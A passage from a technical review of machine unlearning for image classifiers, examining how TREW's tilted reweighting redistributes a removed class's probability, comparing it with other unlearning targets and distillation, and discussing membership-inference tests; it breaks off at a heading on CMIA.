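In ResNet-18, however, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found the clear mismatch described in the previous section. They also trained a network toward the rescaled probabilities and applied CMIA, which here measures how often a car's truck logit looks like a real truck's. The score was 47.2 percent, compared with 90.1 percent for retrained models. This result is less direct evidence about rescaling because the training also changed the network.

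The most obvious difference between the experiments is accuracy, which is about 69 percent for the small networks and 95 percent for ResNet-18. A network that often confuses airplanes with ships and birds gives those classes substantial probability, so their ratios don't depend only on the tiny probabilities that a confident network leaves. A small retrained network is probably unsure about airplanes too, and spreads its probabilities in a similar way. A large retrained network can be confident that a car is a truck, while the rescaled original still spreads its probability across several classes.

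The small networks provide slight evidence for this. When Baumhauer and colleagues increased the number of features from 64 to 1,024, the nearest-neighbour advantage after normalisation rose from 0.086 to 0.174. But accuracy rose only from 66.4 to 70.7 percent, a much smaller difference than the gap between these networks and ResNet-18.

The choice of class and how the probabilities are compared may also matter. The 2020 plot covers only airplanes, whereas the detailed ResNet-18 comparisons cover automobiles, which have one very close neighbour, and frogs. Averages over many images can also agree even when the probabilities for individual images differ. None of these explanations has been tested. A direct test would be to train one architecture to several levels of accuracy, with and without the same class, and compare the rescaled and retrained probabilities image by image at each level.

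## How should the removed probability be shared among similar classes?

On car images, a large network retrained without cars gives trucks more probability than rescaling does. Tilted reweighting, or TREW, corrects for this by multiplying each rescaled probability by a factor that grows with the class's similarity to the forgotten class. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues published TREW at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The first version of their paper called the method RWFT and used the rescaled probabilities without the similarity factor. The factor appears in Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's thesis, which calls the method TRW.

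The thesis illustrates the problem with three groups of points in a plane, A, B and C, where B is closer to A than to C. A classifier retrained without B assigns most of B's points to A with high certainty. The original classifier learned to separate B from A, so it gives many B points a higher probability for C than for A, and rescaling assigns those points to C. A tilt based on the distances between the groups' centres moves the boundary between A and C to about where retraining puts it.

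### Deriving the tilt

The derivation measures distance from the original model's output with the KL divergence, and rescaling stays closest by this measure. The divergence is zero when two distributions are identical, and it grows as the first puts more probability on classes to which the second gives low probability.

TREW adds one requirement. Each retained class y has a score s_y for its similarity to the forgotten class, and the new distribution must have a chosen average score, c. As before, write p for the original probabilities and q for the rescaled ones. The task is to find the distribution t over the retained classes that has the smallest KL divergence from p, subject to

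Σ t(y) = 1 and Σ t(y) s_y = c.

For any distribution over the retained classes, the divergence from p equals the divergence from q plus −ln(1 − p(f|x)). That extra term does not depend on t, so one can minimise the divergence from q instead. The standard technique is to introduce a multiplier for each constraint, here α and β, and set the slope with respect to each t(y) to zero:

ln(t(y)/q(y)) + 1 + α − β s_y = 0.

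Solving for t(y) gives q(y) · exp(β s_y) times a constant, and the constant must make the probabilities sum to one. The tilted distribution is therefore

t(y|x) = q(y|x) exp(β s_y) / Σⱼ q(j|x) exp(β sⱼ).

β sets the strength of the tilt, and β = 0 gives the rescaled probabilities. The slope of the average score with respect to β is the variance of the scores under t, which is positive unless all the scores are equal. The average score therefore rises with β, and each achievable c corresponds to exactly one β. As β approaches infinity, all the probability moves to the class with the highest score.

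The right value of c would be the retrained model's average score, which is unknown without retraining. The operator therefore chooses β directly.

Take the invented car from the section on rescaling, with probabilities of 0.90 for automobile, 0.05 for truck, 0.03 for ship and 0.02 for cat. Suppose the similarity scores are 0.6 for truck, 0.3 for ship and 0.1 for cat, and β is 5:

| Class | Rescaled | exp(β s) | Product | Tilted |
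|---|---|---|---|---|
| truck | 0.50 | 20.09 | 10.04 | 0.857 |
| ship | 0.30 | 4.48 | 1.34 | 0.115 |
| cat | 0.20 | 1.65 | 0.33 | 0.028 |

The average score rises from 0.41 to 0.55. Other distributions with the same average are further from the rescaled one. For example, a distribution with 0.891 for truck, 0.030 for ship and 0.079 for cat has a divergence of 0.37 from it, compared with 0.30 for the tilted distribution.

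Only the differences between scores affect the result, because adding 1 to all three would multiply every product by the same factor, which the normalisation removes. The tilt multiplies the ratio of truck's probability to cat's by exp(5 × 0.5), or about 12, on every image. Equivalently, it adds β s_y to the logit of each retained class before the softmax.

### Tilting compared with simpler rules

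A more obvious way to use the scores is to keep the retained classes' original probabilities and add to each a share of the removed 0.90 in proportion to its similarity score. Truck then gets 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.59, ship gets 0.30 and cat gets 0.11. In the first version of their paper, Wang and colleagues tried giving all the removed probability to the retained class with the highest probability on the image.

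These rules also differ on images of the retained classes. Suppose the original model gives a photograph of a ship 0.02 for automobile, 0.08 for truck, 0.85 for ship and 0.05 for cat. Each cell below lists truck, ship and cat in that order:

| Rule | Photograph of a car | Photograph of a ship |
|---|---|---|
| rescaling | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.082, 0.867, 0.051 |
| all to the top retained class | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.080, 0.870, 0.050 |
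| removed part in proportion to scores | 0.59, 0.30, 0.11 | 0.092, 0.856, 0.052 |
| tilting with β = 5 | 0.857, 0.115, 0.028 | 0.292, 0.693, 0.015 |

Tilting lowers the probability of ship from 0.867 to 0.693, even though the original model gave automobile a probability of only 0.02. The other rules barely change the probabilities for this photograph, because they redistribute only that 0.02. The tilt is equally strong whether the probability of automobile is 0.02 or 0.90.

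The tilt would change the label of some ship images. With these scores, it multiplies the ratio of truck's probability to ship's by about 4.5, so any ship image on which truck has more than 22 percent of ship's probability would be labeled "truck". This shift would be correct if trucks had become 4.5 times as common relative to ships, but deleting the car photographs doesn't change how common trucks are relative to ships.

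A tilt applied to every input would therefore reduce accuracy on the retained classes. The filter has no labels at prediction time to identify which images show cars, but the training data does. TREW uses the tilted probabilities only as a training target for images of the forgotten class, while images of the retained classes keep their ordinary labels.

The rules also respond differently to a very confident original model. For the earlier car with automobile at 0.9999, moving 0.00004 from truck to cat was enough to change the rescaled label. Under the rule that favours the top class, the same shift moves almost all the probability from truck to cat. Under the tilt, truck falls from 0.89 to 0.65 but stays first. Sharing the removed probability in proportion to the scores is the most stable rule, since truck stays at about 0.60 in both cases. But it gives nearly the same output for every confident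 car, and truck can never get much more than 0.60. A retrained model may be much more confident than that about some cars, and it labels a few others as ships.

There is little direct evidence on these alternatives. Wang and colleagues compared the top-class rule with rescaling as targets for three ways of training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Retained accuracy differed by at most 0.3 percentage points and was higher with the top-class rule in two of the three comparisons. The top-class rule scored lower on a standard membership inference test in all three, by between 0.15 and 1.06 points. A lower score means that more of the forgotten images are identified as training data. Most of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The test also used only the score of the forgotten class, so it doesn't measure which rule was closer to a retrained model on the other classes.

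Wang and colleagues suggested that the top-class rule makes forgotten images easier to detect because its output is more concentrated. Their later versions still moved toward a more concentrated target, because the outputs of retrained models were also concentrated.

### When a tilt brings the target closer to retraining

The derivation shows that the tilted distribution is the closest one to the original model for a given average score, but not that it is closer to a retrained model. Wang and colleagues address this in Proposition 3.2, which shows that if the best value of β is positive, every positive β that is not too large approximates the retrained model better than rescaling does.

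One can see why by writing r for the retrained model's probabilities on an image. The KL divergence of r from the tilted distribution is

D(β) = D(0) − β · Σ r(y) s_y + ln Σ q(y) exp(β s_y).

The slope of the divergence with respect to β is the average score under the tilted distribution minus the average score under r. At β = 0, the slope is negative if the retrained model puts more probability on similar classes than rescaling does. In that case, increasing β reduces the divergence until the two averages match. Beyond that point the divergence rises again and eventually exceeds its value at β = 0.

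Suppose a retrained model gives the invented car 0.90 for truck, 0.08 for ship and 0.02 for cat. With the same scores as before, different values of β give:

| β | Truck | Ship | Cat | Divergence of the retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.377 |
| 5 | 0.857 | 0.115 | 0.028 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.968 | 0.029 | 0.003 | 0.056 |
| 20 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.366 |
| 30 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.704 |

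The best β is about 6, but any value between 0 and about 20 is better than no tilt, so the operator has a wide margin for error in this example. Too strong a tilt still does harm because it leaves almost no probability for ship, which the retrained model gives 0.08.

The proposition assumes that the best β is positive, but no theorem guarantees this. If the retrained model instead gave the car probabilities of 0.30 for truck, 0.30 for ship and 0.40 for cat, its average score would be 0.31, below the 0.41 from rescaling. The best β would then be negative, and every positive β would make the target worse. All images of a class also share one β, so even when the assumption holds on average, the tilt can make the target worse for some of them.

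Observations of retrained models support the assumption. Wang and colleagues found the skew for all ten CIFAR-10 classes. Khalil, Setayesh and Li (2025), in *CoUn*, retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without trucks, and it labelled 69.3 percent of the truck photographs as automobiles, 13.5 percent as airplanes and 12.6 percent as ships. The six animal classes together received less than 5 percent. This fits the idea that similar classes take over the removed class's share, but Khalil and colleagues did not compute the original model's rescaled probabilities. Those might have favoured automobiles just as strongly, in which case no tilt would be needed.

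A tilt with one parameter can match only one property of the retrained model, the average score. If two classes have equal scores, the tilt doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities, even if retraining would. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny suggests adding constraints in future work.

### Measuring similarity

TREW takes its similarity scores from the weight vectors in the original model's last layer. Two classes whose vectors point in similar directions respond to similar features. The operator computes the scores in three steps.

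The first step is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the weight vectors vary most and keeps only a chosen number of them. Wang and colleagues keep 32. The next step is to compute the cosine similarity between the forgotten class's vector and each of the others:

cos(w_y, w_f) = (w_y · w_f) / (length of w_y × length of w_f).

This is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Finally, a softmax turns the cosines into scores that sum to one:

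s_y = exp(κ · cos_y) / Σⱼ exp(κ · cosⱼ).

The number κ, called the inverse temperature, controls how much a small difference in cosine affects the scores. The default is 5.

In Wang and colleagues' network, the cosines between automobile and its three nearest classes are 0.937 for truck, 0.922 for ship and 0.919 for airplane. Truck's score is only about 8 percent higher than ship's with κ = 5, but about 4.5 times as high with κ = 100. The scores always lie between 0 and 1, so β alone limits how far the tilt can favour one class over another.

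Similarly, distances between features can identify the class nearest to the removed one but give little indication of how much of the probability it should get. Khalil and colleagues measured how far truck photographs lie from the centre of each other class in the original network's features. On their normalised scale, the distances were 0.93 to automobile, 0.96 to ship and 0.97 to airplane. Yet the retrained model labelled about five times as many trucks "automobile" as "ship" or "airplane", and slightly more "airplane" than "ship", although airplane was farther away.

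Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so if trucks have a cosine of 0.937 with automobiles, automobiles have the same cosine with trucks. This is a limitation because the shares after retraining may not be symmetric, since trucks may have several plausible alternatives and automobiles only one. The softmax allows for some asymmetry, because it compares truck with automobile's other neighbours when automobile is removed, and automobile with truck's other neighbours when truck is removed.

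The softmax also always gives some class the highest probability, even when no similar class is left. *NOVO* (2025) gives an example from a different removal method, designed for vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. The experiment used CIFAR-20, which groups the CIFAR-100 images into 20 broader classes. After removal, the model mostly labelled aquatic mammals as fish and large carnivores as large omnivores and herbivores. It confused one class of vehicles with the other. No retained class was similar to people, and the model mostly labelled them as non-insect invertebrates, a class that includes crabs and snails. A retrained model must also choose some label for people, but there is less reason to expect weight vectors to predict which one when no similar class remains.

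If the weight vectors were perfectly symmetric, as in the simplified model from the previous section, every retained class would get the same score and the tilt would cancel. With ten classes, for example, the cosine between any two weight vectors would be −1/9. TREW therefore depends on the weight vectors of real networks not being perfectly symmetric.

The reported cosines are far from −1/9, which is puzzling because the stated training settings should make the weight vectors sum to nearly zero. They can't do so if they all point in nearly the same direction. The network may have been trained with different settings, or the calculation may have used something other than the raw weight vectors.

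Wang and colleagues tested two other similarity measures for the automobile class. They judged each by its CMIA score, which should be close to the retrained model's 90.1 percent. Cosine similarity scored 82.1 percent and Euclidean distance 77.8 percent, with almost the same accuracy on the retained classes.

The other alternative gave every car its own scores. It represented each class by the average features of its training images, measured the distance from each car to these averages and converted the distances into scores. CMIA fell to 65.6 and retained accuracy from 94.27 to 93.43 percent, even though scores for individual images can reflect that a van-like car resembles a truck more than a sports car does. This may be because the rescaled probabilities already contain the original model's information about each image. Scores computed from the same features could then repeat the model's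 errors, whereas scores for the whole class average them out.

Getting the right shares may not require an explicit score. Khalil and colleagues also trained the original network further on only the retained images, with no target for trucks. The network then labelled 70.3 percent of trucks as automobiles, 12.4 percent as airplanes and 13.1 percent as ships, all within about one percentage point of the retrained model's figures. These are percentages of labels, so the underlying probabilities could still differ, but they suggest that a network's features can produce a similar division without anyone specifying it.

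### How strong the tilt is in practice

To choose β, Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with five values of β and kept the other settings fixed. The standard membership test in the table measures the percentage of forgotten images that an attack classifies as images the model never trained on. Accuracy on the forgotten class was zero for all five values.

| β | Retained accuracy (%) | Standard membership test (%) | CMIA (%) |
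|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.35 | 99.94 | 47.2 |
| 5 | 94.37 | 98.94 | 76.1 |
| 10 | 94.28 | 97.65 | 82.1 |
| 15 | 93.78 | 97.49 | 87.8 |
| 20 | 77.67 | 98.72 | 98.6 |
| retrained model | 94.58 | 100 | 90.1 |

They chose β = 10 as the best balance and used it for every dataset and network. They describe the 98.6 at β = 20 as stronger protection, but a method that imitates retraining should come close to 90.1, not exceed it. β = 15 comes closest, and β = 20 is slightly further off than β = 10. β = 0 would have scored best on the standard test, but it does worst on CMIA.

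The fall in accuracy at β = 20 presumably comes from changes to weights that all the classes share. It is not the effect on ships from the earlier example, since the target applies only to cars. A strong preference for trucks does not require such a loss, since the retrained model has a CMIA of 90.1 and an accuracy of 94.58 percent.

The tilt is weak at TREW's default settings. Wang and colleagues computed truck's share of the tilt factors, exp(β s_truck) divided by the sum of exp(β s_y) over the nine retained classes. The share is 0.15 with these settings, compared with 1/9, or 0.11, under rescaling. If the other eight classes split the rest equally, truck's probability relative to each of them is about 1.4 times what rescaling gives. For the invented car, that would raise truck from 0.50 to only 0.59, far below the 0.857 in the worked example.

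It is hard to see how so small a change could raise CMIA from 47.2 to 82.1, and the tests of the inverse temperature add to the doubt. They used β = 10 throughout:

| Inverse temperature κ | Retained accuracy (%) | CMIA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94.30 | 81.4 |
| 1 | 94.32 | 81.0 |
| 5 | 94.27 | 82.1 |
| 10 | 91.85 | 86.1 |
| 100 | 75.72 | 95.3 |

A truck share of 0.15 at the default settings implies that the six classes less similar to automobile have cosines averaging about 0.87. With those cosines, κ = 0.5 would give truck a share of about 0.114, making the target almost the same as the rescaled one. Yet CMIA was 81.4 at κ = 0.5, compared with 47.2 at β = 0 and 76.1 at β = 5, where the tilt should have been stronger than at κ = 0.5. The strength of the tilt cannot explain all these results, so the runs may have differed in some other way, or some of the figures may be wrong.

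The reported settings also differ between versions of the work. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's thesis gives a softmax temperature of 0.01 as an example, which corresponds to κ = 100. With the reported cosines, truck's share would then be about 0.99, close to the maximum tilt. The thesis nevertheless reports the same CMIA, 82.1, that the later paper reports for κ = 5. The first version of the paper, which had no tilt, lists the same retained accuracy (94.28) and standard membership score (97.65) that the later version lists for β = 10.

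Tests of the PCA step give a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance. CIFAR-10 has only ten weight vectors, which span at most ten dimensions, so keeping 16, 32 or 64 directions should preserve all the information and give the same scores. But CMIA was 83.5 with 16 directions, 82.1 with 32 and 83.5 with 64. Without PCA it was 86.8, closer to the retrained model, although retained accuracy was slightly lower at 93.75 percent. If much of this variation is chance, the 4.3-point advantage of cosine similarity over Euclidean distance could be too. The 34.9-point gap between β = 0 and β = 10 is much larger, but because the settings are in doubt, it is unclear how much of it the tilt caused.

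## What changes when the network is trained toward the new probabilities?

The tilt provides a target for each image of the forgotten class, but the model changes only when someone trains the network toward those targets. TREW starts from the original weights and minimises the sum of two losses. Write u(y|x) for the probability that the network currently gives to class y, and t(y|x) for the target. The training loss is

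average of −ln u(y|x) over retained images x with label y

\+ average of −Σ t(y|x) ln u(y|x) over images x of the forgotten class.

The upper line is ordinary training. The lower line is the same cross-entropy with the target in place of a label.

For the invented car, with automobile at 0.90 and the tilted target for β = 5, the loss starts at 3.08 and reaches its minimum of 0.48 when the output equals the target. Its slope with respect to each logit is u − t, which is initially 0.90 for automobile, −0.807 for truck, −0.085 for ship and −0.008 for cat. A training step therefore lowers the automobile logit, raises the truck logit, and raises the ship and cat logits only slightly.

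Training the network toward the new probabilities makes the changed behaviour part of the network, so someone who obtains a copy cannot switch it off as they could an output filter. But the operator needs access to the weights and to training images from both the removed class and the remaining classes, including photographs that a person may want deleted.

Only one of the method's three variants keeps all the original weights, and it inserts a small trainable layer halfway through the network, which can change everything the network computes after that point. The two-layer variant trains a block in the middle of the network together with the last layer. Yet the first version of the paper by Wang and colleagues claims that the method leaves internal representations unaltered. When they varied which block to train, they credited the better results to a "modest adaptation of mid-level feature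 representations". The score on the standard membership test rose from 94.85 to 96.80 percent, although the higher score varied by 2.80 points between runs.

### What each method trains toward

Other methods train the network in a similar way but choose different targets. For the invented car, the main options are:

| Target | Automobile | Truck | Ship | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random label (here cat) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
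| uniform | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| nearest other class | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| original output with automobile masked | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| tilted, β = 5 | 0 | 0.857 | 0.115 | 0.028 |

Random labels are meant to overwrite the link between the images and their class. Two similar cars may get the labels "cat" and "ship", so the network cannot predict the label unless it memorises each photograph. Without memorising them, it gets the lowest average loss by splitting its probability evenly among the labels, so training on random labels is a noisy way of training toward a nearly uniform target.

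*Boundary Unlearning* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) raised two objections to random labels. If the forgotten class is cars, labelling some of them as cats moves the boundary of the cat class, which harms accuracy on the retained classes. The network's outputs for forgotten images also become much more uncertain than a retrained model's, so those images stand out. Results in *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* support the first objection. A ResNet-18 trained only on randomly labelled images of the forgotten class had 82.18 percent accuracy on the retained classes of CIFAR-10, compared with 95.20 percent for a retrained model.

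*AdaProb* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the uniform distribution because it leaves no confident prediction. It refines these targets before training because exactly uniform outputs would be easy to detect. The refined targets stay as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the original outputs, but each class's total probability over the whole dataset must equal what the uniform targets would give. The solution multiplies each class's original probability by a factor shared by all forgotten images, then normalises. This has the same form as TREW's tilt, but the factors come from class totals instead of similarity, and the forgotten class keeps some probability.

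When AdaProb removed a whole class from a ResNet-18, a membership inference attack's accuracy fell from 71.1 percent on the original model to 51.0 percent, close to the 49.3 percent for a retrained model. On CIFAR-100, the altered network mislabelled 98.25 percent of the images of the forgotten class. Zhao and colleagues report only 5.19 percent for SCRUB, a rival method. But *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* found that SCRUB forgot a CIFAR-100 class completely, so the low figure may reflect how Zhao and colleagues ran it.

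A method can do well against this attack and still produce outputs unlike a retrained model's. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with ResNet, AdaProb's outputs on forgotten images had a KL divergence of 7.89 from the retrained model's, slightly worse than SCRUB's 7.79.

Chen and colleagues chose the nearest other class as the new label because they saw that retrained models put most forgotten images into a few particular classes. Their method, Boundary Shrink, labels each image separately. It changes the pixels in the direction that most increases the loss for the correct class, then records which class the original model predicts. If the model classifies an altered photograph of a car as a truck, the method labels the unaltered photograph "truck" for further training.

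On CIFAR-10, with a small convolutional network, Boundary Shrink reached 83.13 percent accuracy on the retained classes, compared with 81.81 for random labels and 85.74 for retraining. The network still recognised 5.94 percent of the forgotten class's test images. Boundary Shrink was 4.8 times as fast as retraining. The paper's headline figure of 17 times appears to be the average of this speedup and the 29.7 times achieved by a companion method, Boundary Expanding, which trains the forgotten images into an extra class and then deletes that class.

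DELETE, the method in *Decoupled Distillation to Erase*, trains toward the rescaled probabilities. It keeps a frozen copy of the original network as a teacher, masks the forgotten class's logit and uses the softmax of the rest as the target. The reason for this choice becomes clear when the loss is split into two parts:

−ln(1 − u(f|x)) + KL divergence between the target and current ratios among the retained classes.

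The first part of the loss falls as the forgotten class loses probability. The second part keeps the other classes in their original proportions. A single new label would instead set the target to 1 for one class and 0 for the rest.

DELETE uses no retained images, yet it reached 95.03 percent accuracy on the retained classes of CIFAR-10, 0.17 points below retraining, and recognised no images of the forgotten class. The proportions matter a lot when training without retained images. In a further experiment, dividing the teacher's logits by a number T flattened the target toward uniform, and retained accuracy fell to 76.92 percent with T = 5 and 18.81 percent with T = 15.

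Training on retained images can keep retained accuracy high even when the target for forgotten images is poor. Saliency Unlearn, a random-label method that updates only the weights most relevant to the forgotten images, had a retained accuracy of 70.18 percent without retained images and 93.91 percent with them. TREW also trains on retained images, so its high retained accuracy is little evidence that its tilted target is right. The case for that target depends on TREW's outputs for forgotten images.

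In *PeriUn*, Yoo, Han and colleagues change which images the network trains on, rather than the target it trains toward. They removed 3,000 randomly chosen images, not a class, and compared the original model with one retrained without them. The original model had low confidence on most of the images whose labels changed from correct to incorrect. PeriUn therefore applies an existing method, usually with random labels, only to the images on which the model is least confident. With Saliency Unlearn on Tiny-ImageNet, using half the images raised a score for how closely accuracy matched the retrained model's from 74.01 to 96.05 out of 100.

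This reasoning does not apply to class removal. After random deletions, a retrained model still recognises most of the deleted cars because it was trained on other cars. But a model retrained without the whole class must give every car a different label, including the cars that were easiest for the original model.

### Cost and repeated removals

TREW needs only ten passes through the data. On CIFAR-100, the two-layer variant of the first version took about a quarter less time than updating all the weights. The saving is modest because the network must still process every image in full and compute gradients back to the middle layers. The text gives the times as 17.27 and 22.80 minutes, but the chart beside it uses seconds, so only the ratio is usable. DELETE should need less computation per pass, because one class is only 1 percent of the CIFAR-100 images.

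Requests to remove a class may arrive one at a time. Wang and colleagues simulated this by applying TREW repeatedly to a CIFAR-100 network, each time starting from the previous result. They also report joint removal, which gives all the forgotten classes a target of zero in a single round of training. Accuracy on the forgotten classes was zero throughout. Accuracy on the retained classes, in percent, was:

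| Classes removed | One at a time | Jointly | Original model in the joint test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.09 | 77.08 | 77.24 |
| 5 | 74.11 | 76.95 | 77.10 |
| 10 | 72.62 | 74.84 | 76.66 |

Accuracy fell by about four points after ten sequential removals, which is a substantial loss, although Wang and colleagues describe the sequential results as close to the original model's accuracy. A retrained model should become more accurate as more classes are removed, because it has fewer wrong classes to choose from. In the experiments with DELETE, retrained accuracy rose from 77.64 percent with one class removed to 79.08 percent with ten. DELETE reached 77.61 percent after removing ten classes jointly, although the choice of classes may have differed.

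Joint removal looks better than sequential removal, but the comparison is unreliable because the joint figures may come from training toward the rescaled probabilities without the tilt. The same figures appear in the first version of the paper, which had no tilt.

The CMIA score also fell during sequential removal, from 96.29 percent after one class to 87.07 percent after ten. Wang and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate as each round changes features that earlier rounds relied on. They give no scores from retrained models for these classes, so it is unclear how much of the fall is due to error.

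### Does the training change the features?

Training can change the features, but the targets do not require it, as DELETE's target shows most clearly. For the invented car, the proportions among truck, ship and cat already match the target at the start, so the entire loss of 2.30 comes from automobile's probability. Subtracting a large number from the automobile bias would bring the loss almost to zero without changing any features.

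The tilted target is harder to reach by changing biases, because raising the truck bias would also affect photographs of ships. But a last-layer edit could at least come close to it too, by adding an amount to each logit that depends on how car-like the image is, as linear filtration does.

*Decoupled Distillation to Erase* includes a test in which the last layer is frozen and only the earlier layers can change. DELETE still reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, with 95.44 percent accuracy on the retained classes. Boundary Expanding failed the same test, with 69.60 percent on the forgotten class and 39.13 percent on the retained classes. Because the last layer was frozen, DELETE must have changed the features to change the logits. The test shows only that the original last layer no longer recognises the class, and a new last layer trained on the changed features might still recognise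 it.

The best sign that the method of Wang and colleagues changes the network's features is its side effects. In the first version, removing willow tree from a CIFAR-100 network reduced accuracy on maple trees from 73 to 47 percent, on lions from 89 to 82 percent, and on otters from 60 to 53 percent. Rescaling as an output filter cannot reduce accuracy on a retained class, so the training must have caused these losses. Lions and otters look nothing like willows, which suggests that the training disturbed features shared by many classes, although a seven-point drop is only seven test images.

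Wang and colleagues also plot the features using t-SNE, an algorithm that arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. Automobiles form their own group in the original network's plot, but they merge with trucks both in a retrained network and after TREW. On CIFAR-100, beavers merge with shrews in the same way. Saliency Unlearn and a method based on sparse weights leave the automobiles in a fairly separate group.

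These plots are weak evidence that the class is gone from the features. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, and t-SNE reduces them to two dimensions, so it can hide a difference that lies in only a few directions. Suppose the features of cars and trucks each vary with a standard deviation of 1 in all 512 directions, and their averages differ by 6 in one direction. The typical distance is about 32.0 between two cars and about 32.6 between a car and a truck, so a plot based on neighbours would largely mix the two classes. Yet a classifier that uses only the direction in which they differ would be wrong about once in 740 images.

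Cars merge with trucks in plots of retrained networks, but Cai and colleagues found that a new linear classifier can still recognise forgotten classes from such networks' features. The plots also do little to distinguish one target from another. In a t-SNE plot in *Decoupled Distillation to Erase*, DELETE resembles retraining, although it uses no tilt.

TREW's loss rewards the network for distinguishing cars from trucks. The target probability for truck is 1 for real trucks and 0.857 for the invented car. A network that could not tell them apart would have to give both the same output. With equal numbers of each, its average loss could not fall below about 0.29, compared with 0.24 for a network that could tell them apart. This small difference would disappear only if the targets for cars matched the labels for trucks.

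A linear probe or a relearning test would be more informative than a plot. Wang and colleagues report neither for TREW, and nobody else seems to have published one as of December 2026. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) describes a relearning test for other methods that uses only synthetic inputs. Some leading methods left enough structure in the features for the network to separate the forgotten class again.

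### Training a fresh network on the outputs

All the methods above start from the original weights, so anything the training doesn't change remains. An operator could instead use distillation, which trains a new network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of the old one (the teacher). The student starts from random weights, so it can learn about the forgotten class only from the teacher's outputs and the images used for training.

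A network's output probabilities can teach another network to recognise a class it has never seen. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a student network on the probabilities of a teacher trained on MNIST. They left every image of the digit 3 out of the student's training data, but the student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. It had presumably learned from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to 3 on other digits, such as an 8 that looked slightly like a 3.

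Most of the remaining errors came from the student's low bias for 3, which it learned because the digit was rarely a likely answer in its training data. When Hinton, Vinyals and Dean raised that bias by 3.5, the student recognised 996 of the threes, or 98.6 percent. They chose the increase using the test set, so the figure is slightly optimistic. In a more extreme version, the student saw only 7s and 8s in training. It misclassified 47.3 percent of all test digits at first, but only 13.2 percent after they lowered the biases for 7 and 8.

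The training images don't have to resemble the classes. In *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (2020), a student network learned from a CIFAR-10 teacher's outputs on photographs of house numbers and faces, neither of which is a CIFAR-10 class. The student reached 75.87 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

To keep a student from learning what a car is, the operator must both withhold the photographs of cars and remove automobile from the teacher's outputs on every other image. If the teacher gave a photograph of a truck a probability of 0.05 for automobile, the student would learn a little about cars from it, and much more from thousands of such photographs.

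If a teacher's outputs no longer reveal what it knows, distillation can produce a student that lacks the hidden knowledge. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tested this with small language models on Korean and arithmetic. It applied three unlearning methods to the models, then distilled each altered model into a student with random initial weights. The students were harder than their teachers to retrain in the lost ability. The benchmark was a model trained from scratch on filtered data.

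Each student trained for as many steps as the original model. For a classifier, training for that long would give up the main advantage over retraining, though a student can learn from unlabelled images if the original labels are no longer available.

The choice of training images would still matter in an image classifier. If the student trains on photographs of cars with the tilted targets, training rewards it, as it does TREW, for distinguishing a car labeled 0.857 truck from a real truck. Leaving those photographs out removes that reward, and deleting automobile from the targets for the remaining images removes the kind of information from which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's student learned the digit 3.

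## Can someone who sees only the outputs tell that the class was once learned?

An outsider can test an altered classifier by sending it images and studying its answers. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues set this test up as a game. A challenger trains a network on all the classes and then removes one class, such as automobile. The challenger also trains a second network of the same design from scratch, without any automobile images. A coin toss decides which network an examiner receives. The examiner knows which class is in question and must say whether the network ever trained on it. If the removal were perfect, the examiner could only guess and would be right half the time.

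The examiner never sees the original model. In the main version of the game, the examiner has the training images of the retained classes and can train other networks on them to learn how networks trained without car images behave. The examiner also has test images of every class, including cars.

The game tests for past training, which is different from testing whether a class is missing. In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) present an attack that finds the missing class without real images. For each class, it starts from random noise and evolves images to raise the model's probability for that class. The model becomes very confident for the retained classes but much less so for the removed one. Zheng and colleagues demonstrated this difference on a model retrained without the class, so the difference does not show that a model ever learned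 it. If each class is a person, the difference may still reveal that someone asked for deletion.

### What accuracy and ordinary membership inference miss

Accuracy on cars does not help the examiner, because it is zero for both networks. Kodge, Saha and Roy (2023) also point out in *Deep Unlearning* that a model can pass the accuracy test through crude tricks, such as lowering the class's bias or replacing every prediction of the class with a random label.

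Ordinary membership inference relies on networks' tendency to be more confident about images they trained on. In Kodge and colleagues' version, a simple classifier learns to tell retained training images from retained test images by one number, the probability of the correct class. It then labels the training images of the forgotten class, and the score is the percentage it labels as images the model never trained on. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the original model scores 0.03 percent and a retrained model scores 100 percent. This is the standard membership test in the results for TREW.

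The test is poorly suited to class removal. For a photograph of a car, it uses only the probability of automobile, which is near zero in most models that have forgotten the class. The simple classifier was trained on retained images, few of which have such low values, so its result may be arbitrary. For SCRUB on CIFAR-10, Kodge and colleagues report a score of 0 and Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues report 85.0, although both used a ResNet-18 and SCRUB had zero accuracy on the forgotten class in both cases.

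In *Weight initialization based on gradient similarity for versatile machine unlearning*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) show how much an attack's score can depend on what it measures. They removed one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18 with several methods. The retrained model and six of the altered ones had zero accuracy on the class, and an attack based on the probability of the correct class scored all seven at 100 percent. A second attack, based on entropy (how evenly a model spreads its probability over the classes), scored the retrained model at 44.6 percent, Saliency Unlearn at 35.2 and a method called Scissorhands at 50.5. A real attacker could try several measurements and use the most revealing one.

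### How CMIA works

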